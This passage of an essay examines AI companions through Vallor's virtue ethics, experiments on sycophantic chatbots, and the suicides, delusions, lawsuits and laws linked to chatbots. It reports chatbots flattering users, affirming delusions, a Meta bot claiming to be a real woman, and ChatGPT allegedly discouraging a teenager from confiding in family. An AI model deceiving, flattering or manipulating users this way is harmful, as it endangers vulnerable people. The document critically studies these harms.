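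| Empathy | Openness to being moved by others' feelings to help them | Notice that someone has gone quiet | It puts any feelings it professes into words |
| Care | Meeting other people's needs in person, attentively and skilfully | Fetch medicine for someone with flu | It has no needs for her to meet |
| Courage | "Intelligent fear and hope" about technology | Knock on a door and risk being unwelcome | It never turns her away |
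| Technomoral wisdom | Combining the other virtues with good judgement | Work out whether a friend wants advice or sympathy | Little depends on whether she gets it right |

Vallor's definition of courage concerns the dangers and opportunities of technology, so knocking on a door is an example of ordinary courage. Courage in her sense might lead Ella to try an AI companion without dreading it or expecting it to solve her problems.

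Using an AI companion does take self-control. Dana, who keeps talking to hers past eleven, has far more chances to practise it than she would with a dull companion. But she usually gives in, and giving in can also become a habit.

### Moral deskilling

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) draws on the study of work to suggest that information technology could affect moral skills much as automation affected job skills. Automation made the skills of many machinists and artisans less valuable, while engineers and office workers had to learn new ones. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

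A person can have a moral skill without being virtuous, as a con man does when he reads people's feelings well. But Vallor regards moral skills as prerequisites for virtue, because someone who wants to comfort a grieving friend and doesn't know how will often fail. She also thinks technology could teach people new moral skills or improve old ones, though she doubts that markets and culture currently favour this.

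The harm from an AI companion probably depends partly on the user's age. Ess (2025) compares virtues to playing a musical instrument, since both need practice. A pianist who quits at 50 can usually resume more easily than someone who never learned can start. Similarly, Owen, who has had decades of friendships, may have less to lose from his quiet evenings than a 13-year-old who has hardly begun to practice friendship.

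In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) criticises Vallor for concentrating on individuals. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping people from developing the right traits. The same could be true of companionship. If a university closes its common rooms because students stay in their bedrooms, Ella will have fewer places to practise friendship even if she never uses an AI companion again.

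### What The AI Mirror adds

Vallor's 2024 book, *The AI Mirror*, compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect what people have written and done. She told Nautilus that the face in a bathroom mirror has no warmth or depth, and that a reflection of a mind is likewise not a mind. She also criticised a Silicon Valley ideal of intelligence that aims to remove all friction and ambiguity. To a companion's maker, friction is a reason for users to leave, but Vallor sees dealing with it as part of how people learn to live together.

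Practice remains central to the book. "We acquire virtues by doing," Vallor writes, in a passage quoted in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, and she warns that automated reasoning can crowd out people's own moral reasoning. This part of her argument does not depend on machines being mindless, since a companion with real insight could crowd out practice just as much, perhaps more.

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor also places much of the blame on people, arguing that AI can devalue humanity only because people have already done so. "Knowing others, and having others come to know us, is expensive," she writes, and people who cannot afford it are being offered AI instead. On this view, if Walter's day centre closed to save money and he then bought an AI companion, his isolation began with the closure.

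The reviewer for Comment complains that Vallor says little about how to use AI well. Vallor does give one helpful example, an AI that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors instead of counselling them itself. A companion built on the same principle would try to find Walter a visitor.

### The argument from lost practice

These ideas support an argument against heavy use of agreeable companions.

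1. People learn some virtues only by dealing with others who resist them, disappoint them and need them.
2. Agreeable companions offer company without those demands.
3. Heavy users therefore get less practice in dealing with such people.
4. People who practise these virtues less come to have less of them.
5. So heavy use of agreeable companions weakens people's characters.

The word "only" makes step 1 hard to prove. People may also learn patience from growing vegetables, and some learn about other minds from novels. Critics could make the weaker claim that people learn some virtues mainly from difficult people. Even this claim would need testing, and researchers would have to follow people who had more or less contact with difficult people and compare how those virtues developed.

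Step 2 is about products, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some models almost never agree with users inappropriately, and some romantic companions sulk, act jealous and block their users after arguments. But being difficult does not make companions good teachers, because a user who placates a jealous character has met nobody's needs and may have learned to give way to unreasonable demands.

For step 3, researchers need records of how users spend their time and with whom. Counting hours is not enough, because an hour of nodding along to a friend exercises fewer virtues than ten minutes of making up after a quarrel. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people, which supports this step for general assistants.

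Step 4 may fail even if the first three hold. A pianist who cuts daily practice from four hours to three may play as well as ever. Ella may get enough practice from her seminars, her family and perhaps a Saturday job. *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University, notes that automating a task in other areas of life reduces people's skill at it, and asks whether the same will happen to moral skill.

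Answering that question for AI companions would take years. Researchers could not rely on asking users how patient they are, because impatient people may not know they are impatient. They would do better to ask users' flatmates and relatives, or to watch how users behave when someone contradicts them.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to a test so far, with five preregistered experiments on 3,075 American adults in early 2026. All the chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic version supported users' views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one, used in only two of the experiments, questioned users' reasoning. The table shows differences in standard deviations.

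| People | What they did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Rated the support they wanted from an AI or from someone close | Wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from people, but about as much practical advice from either |
| 391 | Discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI | Felt that the sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), but not more useful information |
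| 592 | Did the same, then imagined raising the problem with someone close | After the sycophantic AI, expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt they had already talked enough (0.26) |
| 1,364 | Talked to one of the three AIs for three weeks, or to none | After the sycophantic AI, were less satisfied with their social interactions than after the neutral one (0.20) |
| 500 | Tried all three AIs and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

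The first two experiments show why a sycophantic AI might compete with friends. People wanted comfort and validation mainly from those close to them, and the AI was good at providing both.

In the three-week experiment, the AI groups had 12 conversations each. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. At the end, participants with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, than among participants with the neutral AI.

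Average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference would move a person ranked 50th out of 100 in satisfaction down to about 58th. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and they did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by others or in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

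Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 0.079 points of the 0.19-point drop in satisfaction, or about 41%. But this part of the analysis is weaker than the randomised comparison, because someone who has had a bad week with her friends will probably feel both less understood by them and less satisfied, whatever the chatbot said.

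### What the experiments show about character

The satisfaction result supports a different argument from the one about lost practice. If heavy use weakens character by reducing practice, people should have spent less time with others, but they did not. They seem to have found human company slightly less rewarding. This lower satisfaction could reduce practice later, if Ella finds her flatmates disappointing and starts avoiding them, but three weeks was too short to tell.

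Lower satisfaction also does not mean that anyone's character got worse. A woman whose friends never listen may become dissatisfied because she has finally noticed this, and then make better friends. The finding would be relevant to character if dissatisfied users also became less patient or generous, but the researchers did not observe how participants treated their friends.

Intellectual humility is closer to a virtue, and the lack of any change in it is mildly reassuring. But Vallor describes virtues as habits that form gradually, so both she and her opponents should expect little change after 12 conversations.

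In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility. The results may differ because Cheng's team compared flattery with criticism rather than with neutral replies.

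The comparison with neutral AI also doesn't show whether sycophantic AI is worse for social satisfaction than no AI. The researchers measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. They had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so another team should try to repeat the result.

The 54.6% who chose flattery were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective. People therefore seem to have known roughly what they were getting. On Vallor's account, self-control includes wanting what is good for oneself, so preferring easy understanding to objectivity might be a small failure of self-control, though it might also be a sensible choice for someone who has had a terrible day.

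### Whether habits carry over

Critics also worry that companions teach bad habits. In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu discuss Cappuccio and colleagues' point that users never face the discomfort of being judged or questioned by a voice assistant. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that users will become self-indulgent and less empathetic towards people. A man who snaps at his companion every evening, for example, might start snapping at his wife.

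Miyahara and Shimizu doubt this. Talking to a chatbot is quite different from talking to a person, so habits from one may not carry over to the other. They note that critics of violent video games made a similar prediction, and that the evidence for it is mixed.

If habits do not carry over, companions will neither make users rude to other people nor help shy users practise conversation. The argument from lost practice still holds, because it depends only on users spending evenings with a companion rather than with people.

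If habits do carry over to friendships, it matters which ones the companion encourages. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third experiment, one flattering conversation led people to expect talking with a friend to be harder work, which suggests that expectations, at least, carry over a little.

### Companions as rehearsal

Defenders reply that companions can prepare people for human company. Blush, an AI dating simulator, promises to help users "learn and practice relationship skills in a safe and fun environment". The Blog of the APA's *Cyber Intimacies* (2025) quotes this claim sceptically, but accepts that people with social anxiety, among others, might benefit from such technology. It also points out that the bond with a companion has to feel real. This creates a conflict for the maker, because users of a good training tool eventually stop needing it, but a subscription app earns more if they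 stay.

A very agreeable companion also gives users little practice at handling the difficulties of friendship. In the University of Minnesota interview, Valerie Tiberius says that a chatbot does not prepare anyone for friendship if it is sycophantic, never causes grief and can be switched off without repercussions.

But for someone too anxious to speak to strangers, saying anything at all may be the first step, and a companion that cannot humiliate him makes it easier. The companion could then gradually become less accommodating by misunderstanding him, disagreeing or acting bored. Some autistic users might prefer to rehearse one situation, such as asking a colleague to turn down a radio, more times than most friends would have the patience for.

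The evidence that rehearsal works is thin. Knox and colleagues cite promising research on voice agents for autistic adolescents, and some companion users told Yuan and colleagues that they had practised for social situations. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, though a trial of 183 volunteers is weak evidence about shy or autistic users in particular. In a better test, shy people would practise with a companion, and strangers would then talk with them and with a comparison group, rating the conversations without knowing who had practised.

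The comparison group should practise with people. Santa Clara University's *The Flip Side of Interacting for Too Long with a Chatbot* recommends partner dancing, especially classes where people change partners every few minutes. Dancers have to adjust to strangers with different levels of skill, and each awkward encounter is soon over. For many shy people, a class like this might offer much of the safety of an AI companion, along with some of the difficulty of dealing with real people. It would be less useful to someone who cannot yet bring himself to attend.

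### People without good models

Another reply is that some people have had the wrong kind of practice. Vallor's account of habituation relies on good examples to follow, and not everybody has them. Suppose Marcus grew up with a father who shouted and never apologised. His father resisted and disappointed him, but Marcus learned mainly to hide his feelings. Step 1 of the argument therefore needs a qualification, because difficult people teach virtue only under fairly good conditions.

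A companion could show Marcus what it is like when someone listens, asks a question and admits a mistake. He might then recognise such behaviour in other people and try it himself. But he would be learning from something that has nothing to lose by apologising. He would also get used to attention that no friend could keep up, and a sycophantic companion would tell him that his shouting was understandable. At best, a companion could give him an idea of how decent people behave, but he would still have to practise behaving that way when he and the other person were both angry.

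### Earlier fears about new media

Philosophers have worried about artificial company before. Vallor's *Social Networking and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two early critics of online life. Albert Borgmann warned in 1992 that its glamour would leave people "resentful and defeated" when they had to return to ordinary reality. He also noted that people could make an online acquaintance vanish whenever that person became a burden. Hubert Dreyfus thought online relationships lacked the risk that real commitment requires.

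Parts of these forecasts were wrong. Dreyfus expected people to play with anonymous identities, but Facebook's users mostly appeared as themselves. Borgmann imagined people sitting at home and did not foresee that they would use their phones to arrange to meet. Within five years of Facebook's launch, researchers had found that most users of social networks used them mainly to keep up with people they also knew offline. Defenders of AI companions can reasonably expect some of today's fears to prove wrong too.

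However, social networks escaped some of these criticisms because their users were talking to other people. Vallor (2012), in *Flourishing on Facebook*, argued that social media support friendship particularly when they supplement meeting in person rather than replace it. Messaging an AI companion usually leads to more messaging, not to dinner together as it can with a friend. Borgmann's remark about returning to reality fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding fairly well, although their participants were only slightly less satisfied, which is much milder than "defeated".

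Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor underestimates how well people correct their confusions about new technology. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked photographs of fairies, but people have since learned what photographs can and cannot prove. They may likewise learn not to mistake a chatbot for a person. That would reduce deception, but the argument from lost practice applies even to users who make no such mistake.

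Vallor sees some grounds for hope. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls Borgmann's observation that people took up cooking with new enthusiasm after the microwave had nearly replaced it. Friendship might revive in a similar way, although people could relearn cooking on their own from recipe books, while someone who wants to revive a neighbourhood's social life needs neighbours who want the same.

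### Telling real company from simulated company

Miyahara and Shimizu propose that living well with chatbots requires a distinct skill, telling genuine social interaction from imitation, which they regard as part of what Vallor calls technomoral wisdom. Aristotle held that a virtue lies between two extremes, and they argue that compassion can go too far. A kind person listens when a colleague asks for better treatment, but someone who responds the same way to every machine that produces the same words fails to notice how the situations differ.

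One of the skill's two parts is keeping a critical distance from first impressions. People usually see at once that a friend is delighted, or that a stranger with her arms full wants to open a door, and they rarely check whether they are looking at a being with a mind. That habit was safe when almost nothing without a mind seemed to have one. With chatbots, people need to notice such impressions and sometimes resist them.

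The other part is paying attention to how the conversation got to this point. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because it had told him about its feelings. But Lemoine had first suggested to LaMDA that it would like more people to know it was sentient. The writer Janelle Shane showed how little such answers prove when she asked another language model what it was like to be a squirrel and it replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

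Dana could use the same method. If her companion writes that it missed her, she can scroll up and see whether she had just asked whether it had. If the message was unprompted, she would have to consider the training that produced it and the company that profits if she replies.

People can overdo this kind of suspicion. Someone who habitually checked every affectionate message for a hidden cause might become a worse friend, since friendship requires taking some things on trust. The skill therefore includes knowing when not to check, which people probably learn by having friends.

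Discernment also offers only partial protection, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can sway people even when they know it comes from an AI. Even perfect discernment cannot replace practice, so Ella may know exactly what her companion is and still not be learning how to share a kitchen.

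## Severe harm, vulnerable users and the duties of makers

The harms discussed so far are mostly gradual, like the dinners Ella misses with her flatmates. But several families say a chatbot contributed to their child's death, and psychiatrists have treated people whose delusions grew during long conversations with one. Such cases can occur even if companions do the average user little harm, or some good.

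### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose that a companion severely harms a proportion p of its users. The chance that a trial of n people includes no such case is

(1 − p)^n,

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a trial of 2,000 people, roughly the size of the steering-vector trial, found no severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 150,000 people.

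The rate could be even higher among people unlike the volunteers, because many people in the reported cases were already unwell or talked to a chatbot for hours at a time.

Peanuts need warning labels because they kill a few people, even though they do most people no harm. Makers of AI companions may likewise have duties to the few users their products could severely harm, whatever the average effect. Those duties depend on whether makers can foresee the danger and how difficult or expensive it would be to reduce.

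### What makes a user vulnerable

A user is vulnerable if replies that would do most people little harm could harm that user severely. If a companion agrees with Tom that his sister doesn't care about him, he may put off calling her. If it agrees with a man who believes his sister is poisoning him, he may stop eating or attack her.

Teenagers are vulnerable partly because they have had few relationships to compare with the one they have with a companion, and because they often need an adult's help to see a doctor. Isolated people have nobody nearby to contradict the companion or notice that something is wrong. People in a suicidal crisis often see fewer ways out than they have. The most dangerous period may pass within hours, so what a listener says during that time is especially important.

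Dohnány and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that some people with mental illness update their beliefs in unusual ways and find it harder to test them against reality. A sycophantic chatbot that adapts to such a person can strengthen a delusional belief. The person then expresses the belief more firmly, and the chatbot adapts again. The formal model of Tom and his sister has the same loop, except that Tom starts out undecided.

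These conditions do not cover everyone at risk. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had begun to have episodes of confusion when he started romantic chats with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York to visit. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. The defenders assume that users know they are talking to software, but Wongbandue did not know this.

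Vulnerability also changes over time. A woman who is well when she signs up may be in crisis a year later, after a bereavement, so a maker can't simply sort customers into safe and vulnerable when they register. It can expect many vulnerable customers, though, because a product that promises companionship attracts lonely people.

### Deaths that led to lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that he had grown attached to one character and withdrawn from other people, and that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards.

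In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties then settled. His heavy use of the app and his death are undisputed, but because of the settlement, no court decided whether the app caused his death.

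*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August and submitted his conversations as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his family and presented itself as the one that understood him. They also say OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and nobody acted.

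OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards by saying he was writing about a character, and that ChatGPT had advised him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the conversations, because a hundred referrals to a crisis line would not cancel out a reply that persuaded a boy not to tell his mother. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind people have with a companion.

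The Raines' case was still unresolved in December 2026, and many other cases were also in court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says that ChatGPT conversations led him to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the family's suit, accuses OpenAI of negligence.

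Eight state attorneys general filed separate complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. This is close to the critics' general argument, which the states still have to prove. Many of the private suits are proceeding together in California.

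### Delusions reinforced by chatbots

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By August 2025 he had received many accounts from users, relatives and journalists that seemed to fit his suggestion. The press called this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Some psychiatrists dislike the term because most of the reports describe delusions without other features of psychosis, such as hallucinations.

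Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 such patients in 2025, mostly young adults with existing vulnerabilities. By contrast, more than 60% of members of the Human Line Project, a support group, had no history of mental illness. People who join a support group are not a representative sample, and some illnesses go undiagnosed until the first serious episode.

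The consequences can extend to other people. In August 2025 an American man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. In a lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. The episode shows that a change in training can accidentally make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but it does not show that the update made anyone ill.

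### What case reports can show about cause

A well-documented case can show that something is possible and how it might happen. Chat logs are unusually good evidence for this because they record what the chatbot wrote, when, and how the person responded. For example, they can show whether the chatbot or the user first suggested a conspiracy.

But a chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025), in *"You're Not Crazy"*, describe a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. It had told her that she wasn't crazy. She was also grieving, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had not slept for about a day and a half. Any of these could have contributed, and the chatbot may have affected her only because of them. Even then, it would still be a cause if she would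 not have developed the belief without it.

Counting cases does not give a rate either. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and their risk is average, about

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000

of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand, and some would have told it how they felt. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths, and if they lowered it by 1%, there would be 900 fewer. Nobody could detect either change by counting news reports or lawsuits.

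OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures are a good reason to take safeguards seriously, but they include people who were already ill before using the chatbot. To estimate how many people chatbots make worse, researchers would need to link companies' usage records to health services' medical records and compare similar people who used chatbots differently.

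### Users who say a companion kept them alive

Some users say a companion saved their lives. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and were lonelier than typical students. Thirty (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

The students surveyed had chosen Replika and were still using it, and the survey had no comparison group. People often survive a suicidal crisis without help, and may then credit whatever they were doing at the time. The survey also could not include anyone who had died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they leave out people whose deaths a companion may have prevented. Counting both kinds of report would therefore not show whether companions prevent more deaths than they cause.

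Suppose someone did work out the balance and found that companions prevented 100 deaths a year and contributed to 60 others (the numbers are invented). Withdrawing companions would then lead to 40 more deaths a year. But the makers would still be responsible for any of the 60 that reasonable care would have prevented, just as a hospital that saves thousands of patients is still liable for one it kills through negligence.

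### Companionship or design

The behaviour alleged in these cases includes agreeing with delusions, claiming to be real, discouraging someone from confiding in relatives and carrying on as usual after clear signs of danger. A companion can be good company without doing any of this, and some products avoid related faults, as Flourish did when users said goodbye. This suggests that much of the danger comes from how makers build and supervise companions.

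However, a flaw that would be a nuisance in a recipe assistant could be fatal in a companion. People confide more in something they feel close to and give its opinions more weight. They also talk to it for longer, and safeguards have been weakest in long conversations. Losing the companion can also hurt them.

Some critics conclude that makers should withdraw companions, and VanderWeele and Teubner propose withdrawing most or all of them. These critics could argue that long, intimate conversation is the product itself, so no redesign can remove the conditions in which safeguards fail. But it is hard to decide what to withdraw. Adam Raine used a general assistant that he had started using for homework. Most people who turn to AI for emotional support seem to use such assistants, so closing every dedicated companion app would not affect them.

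Others would keep companions but redesign them. Makers could train models not to endorse delusions or claim to be human, and to bring in other people when a user is in danger. This would protect vulnerable adults as well as children, including people whose vulnerability nobody has noticed. It depends on companies doing it well even when it may reduce engagement, and on someone being able to check that they have.

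The remaining position protects minors and leaves adults free. It fits the objection to paternalism, since Mill excluded children from his principle. But a boundary at 18 would not have helped Wongbandue, who was 76, or the many adults among those with reported delusions. Such a boundary also requires companies to know users' ages. In a technology think tank report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) regards age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas carried over from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

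The second and third positions are compatible. Adults lose almost nothing from a rule against telling users that a chatbot is a real woman waiting in New York, so there is little reason to limit the rule to children. A ban on romantic role-play would take away something adults value, so it is easier to justify for 13-year-olds alone.

### A standard for appropriate relationships

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who include Shannon Vallor, propose a goal for redesign. They draw on several ethical traditions to identify four values that make relationships between people appropriate: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They then describe four ways a relationship with an AI assistant can go wrong.

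1. It causes the user direct emotional or physical harm.
2. It limits the user's opportunities for personal development.
3. It exploits the user's emotional dependence.
4. It makes the user materially dependent without an adequate commitment to the user's needs.

The deaths alleged in the lawsuits would be failures of the first kind. Ella's relationship might fail in the second way, and a companion that pleads with Dana to stay up would fail in the third. Walter depends on his companion to remind him about his tablets, so the relationship would fail in the fourth way if its maker could switch the companion off without telling anyone, even if every conversation had been kind.

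The standard is useful because it applies to a whole relationship. A tester might find nothing wrong with any one of Ella's chats, and would have to look at how she spent her evenings over a year to see the problem. The standard also places duties on developers, who can foresee and change things that users can't.

The four values can conflict. Care might lead a companion to tell Walter's niece that he sounds depressed, while respect for his autonomy might lead it to keep what he said private. Human professionals handle the same conflict with rules about when danger overrides confidentiality. Makers of companions will need similar rules, and users should know them in advance.

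### Whether companies commodify loneliness

James Muldoon and Jul Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, doubt that better design is enough. They argue that companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product. Their title adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism", which describes an attachment to something that stands in the way of one's flourishing. On this view, a lonely man who hopes for intimacy with his AI companion gets just enough to keep him paying, but the companion cannot return his attachment.

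Making money from a need is not wrong in itself. A dentist can rightly earn a living from toothache, but it would be wrong to profit from keeping teeth bad. The charge is therefore strongest where a company earns less when users make friends, knows this, and designs its product accordingly. Subscriptions create that incentive when people cancel them because they no longer need company. It is harder to show whether companies act on the incentive, and the answer may well differ between them.

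Rules for products also do nothing about the causes of isolation that Vallor points to, such as the closure of Walter's day centre. A better companion would help him, and so would reopening the centre.

### Harm that users describe, and the harm of losing a companion

Users' complaints often differ from those in the lawsuits. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Some users had come to feel that Replika had needs they had to attend to, and the harms resembled those of a bad human relationship. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika that users had posted online. It found harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and privacy violations, among other things. People tend to post conversations that are shocking or funny, so neither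 study shows how common such behaviour is.

Safety measures can hurt users too. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users said the companion they knew had become cold or seemed like someone else. The company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. OpenAI likewise brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days of removing it in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

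The more attached people are to a companion, the more it may need changing, and the more the change will hurt. Users' grief doesn't justify keeping an unsafe model running for ever, but it is a reason for makers to give notice, make changes gradually where the danger allows it, and tell users plainly what has changed so that they don't think the companion has turned against them. Character.AI took a similar approach when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, first limiting them to two hours a day and then reducing the limit.

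A companion can also disappear because its maker runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if nobody bought it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes the lawsuits from families, but Harrison Dupré also mentions significant revenue problems, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

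On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves, a company that the adult users did not choose will own the software and the record of what they confided to their companions.

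### What makers have changed

Age limits are the most visible change. Character.AI has banned open-ended chat for minors, and OpenAI has introduced parental controls and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. In August 2025, OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. It said then that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent, but the state attorneys general now allege the opposite.

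Makers have also trained models to respond differently. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on a new version of GPT-5. OpenAI used automated graders to assess how often the old and new versions behaved as it wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Topic | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
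| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

These are large improvements, consistent with other tests in which some recent models almost never agreed with users inappropriately. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the test, which measured the replies, not what happened to users afterward. A 9% failure rate in the hardest conversations about suicide is also worrying for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

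### What lawmakers have required

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common themes: telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not passing chatbots off as licensed professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

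Two newer laws go further. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026. California had added a requirement for independent audits in September. The table compares these with the earlier rules and the European Union's.

| Law | Takes effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation (AI Act) | February 2025 | Forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, where they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
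| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Companies must have a procedure for suicidal users and regularly remind people that the companion is not human |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Companies must publish a procedure for suicidal users, remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and keep sexual content from them; injured users can sue |
| New York's ban on unsafe features | January 2027 | Forbids about a dozen kinds of behaviour with under-18s, such as suggesting that the chatbot is real; the state can seek damages or a shutdown |
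| California's audit law | Signed September 2026 | Developers must assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit |

The EU ban covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator need not always prove that a company intended to do so. But the ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It would probably cover a companion that played on a suicidal teenager's attachment to keep him from telling his parents, but probably not one that delayed a goodbye by 40 seconds.

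The American laws are more specific, which makes them easier to enforce, but also makes it easier for companies to comply without helping anyone. For example, a company can comply with a rule on reminders by showing a notice every three hours that users dismiss without reading. New York's newer law is better in this respect because it forbids the behaviour itself.

### Whether the measures work

There is good evidence that companies can change how models respond, but very little that any measure has prevented severe harm. Reminders that a companion is not human have an obvious purpose for someone like Wongbandue, but will probably do less for users who already know this, since Cheng and colleagues found that knowing it did not weaken the effect of flattery.

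A 15-year-old barred from Character.AI by its age limit may talk to his friends instead, or he may lie about his age on an app with weaker safeguards. Nobody can say whether the ban protected teenagers without knowing how many do each. The effect of crisis referrals is also hard to judge. A company can count how often it displays a helpline number, but the count does not show how many people called or whether they were safer afterwards.

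Because nine state laws take effect in 2027, researchers could compare teenagers in those states with similar teenagers elsewhere. They would learn more from common outcomes, such as sleep and time with friends, than from suicides, which are so rare that only a very large effect would show. Companies could answer some questions much sooner because they already test new features on random samples of their users. For example, they could find out within weeks whether an eleven o'clock reminder gets people like Dana to bed.
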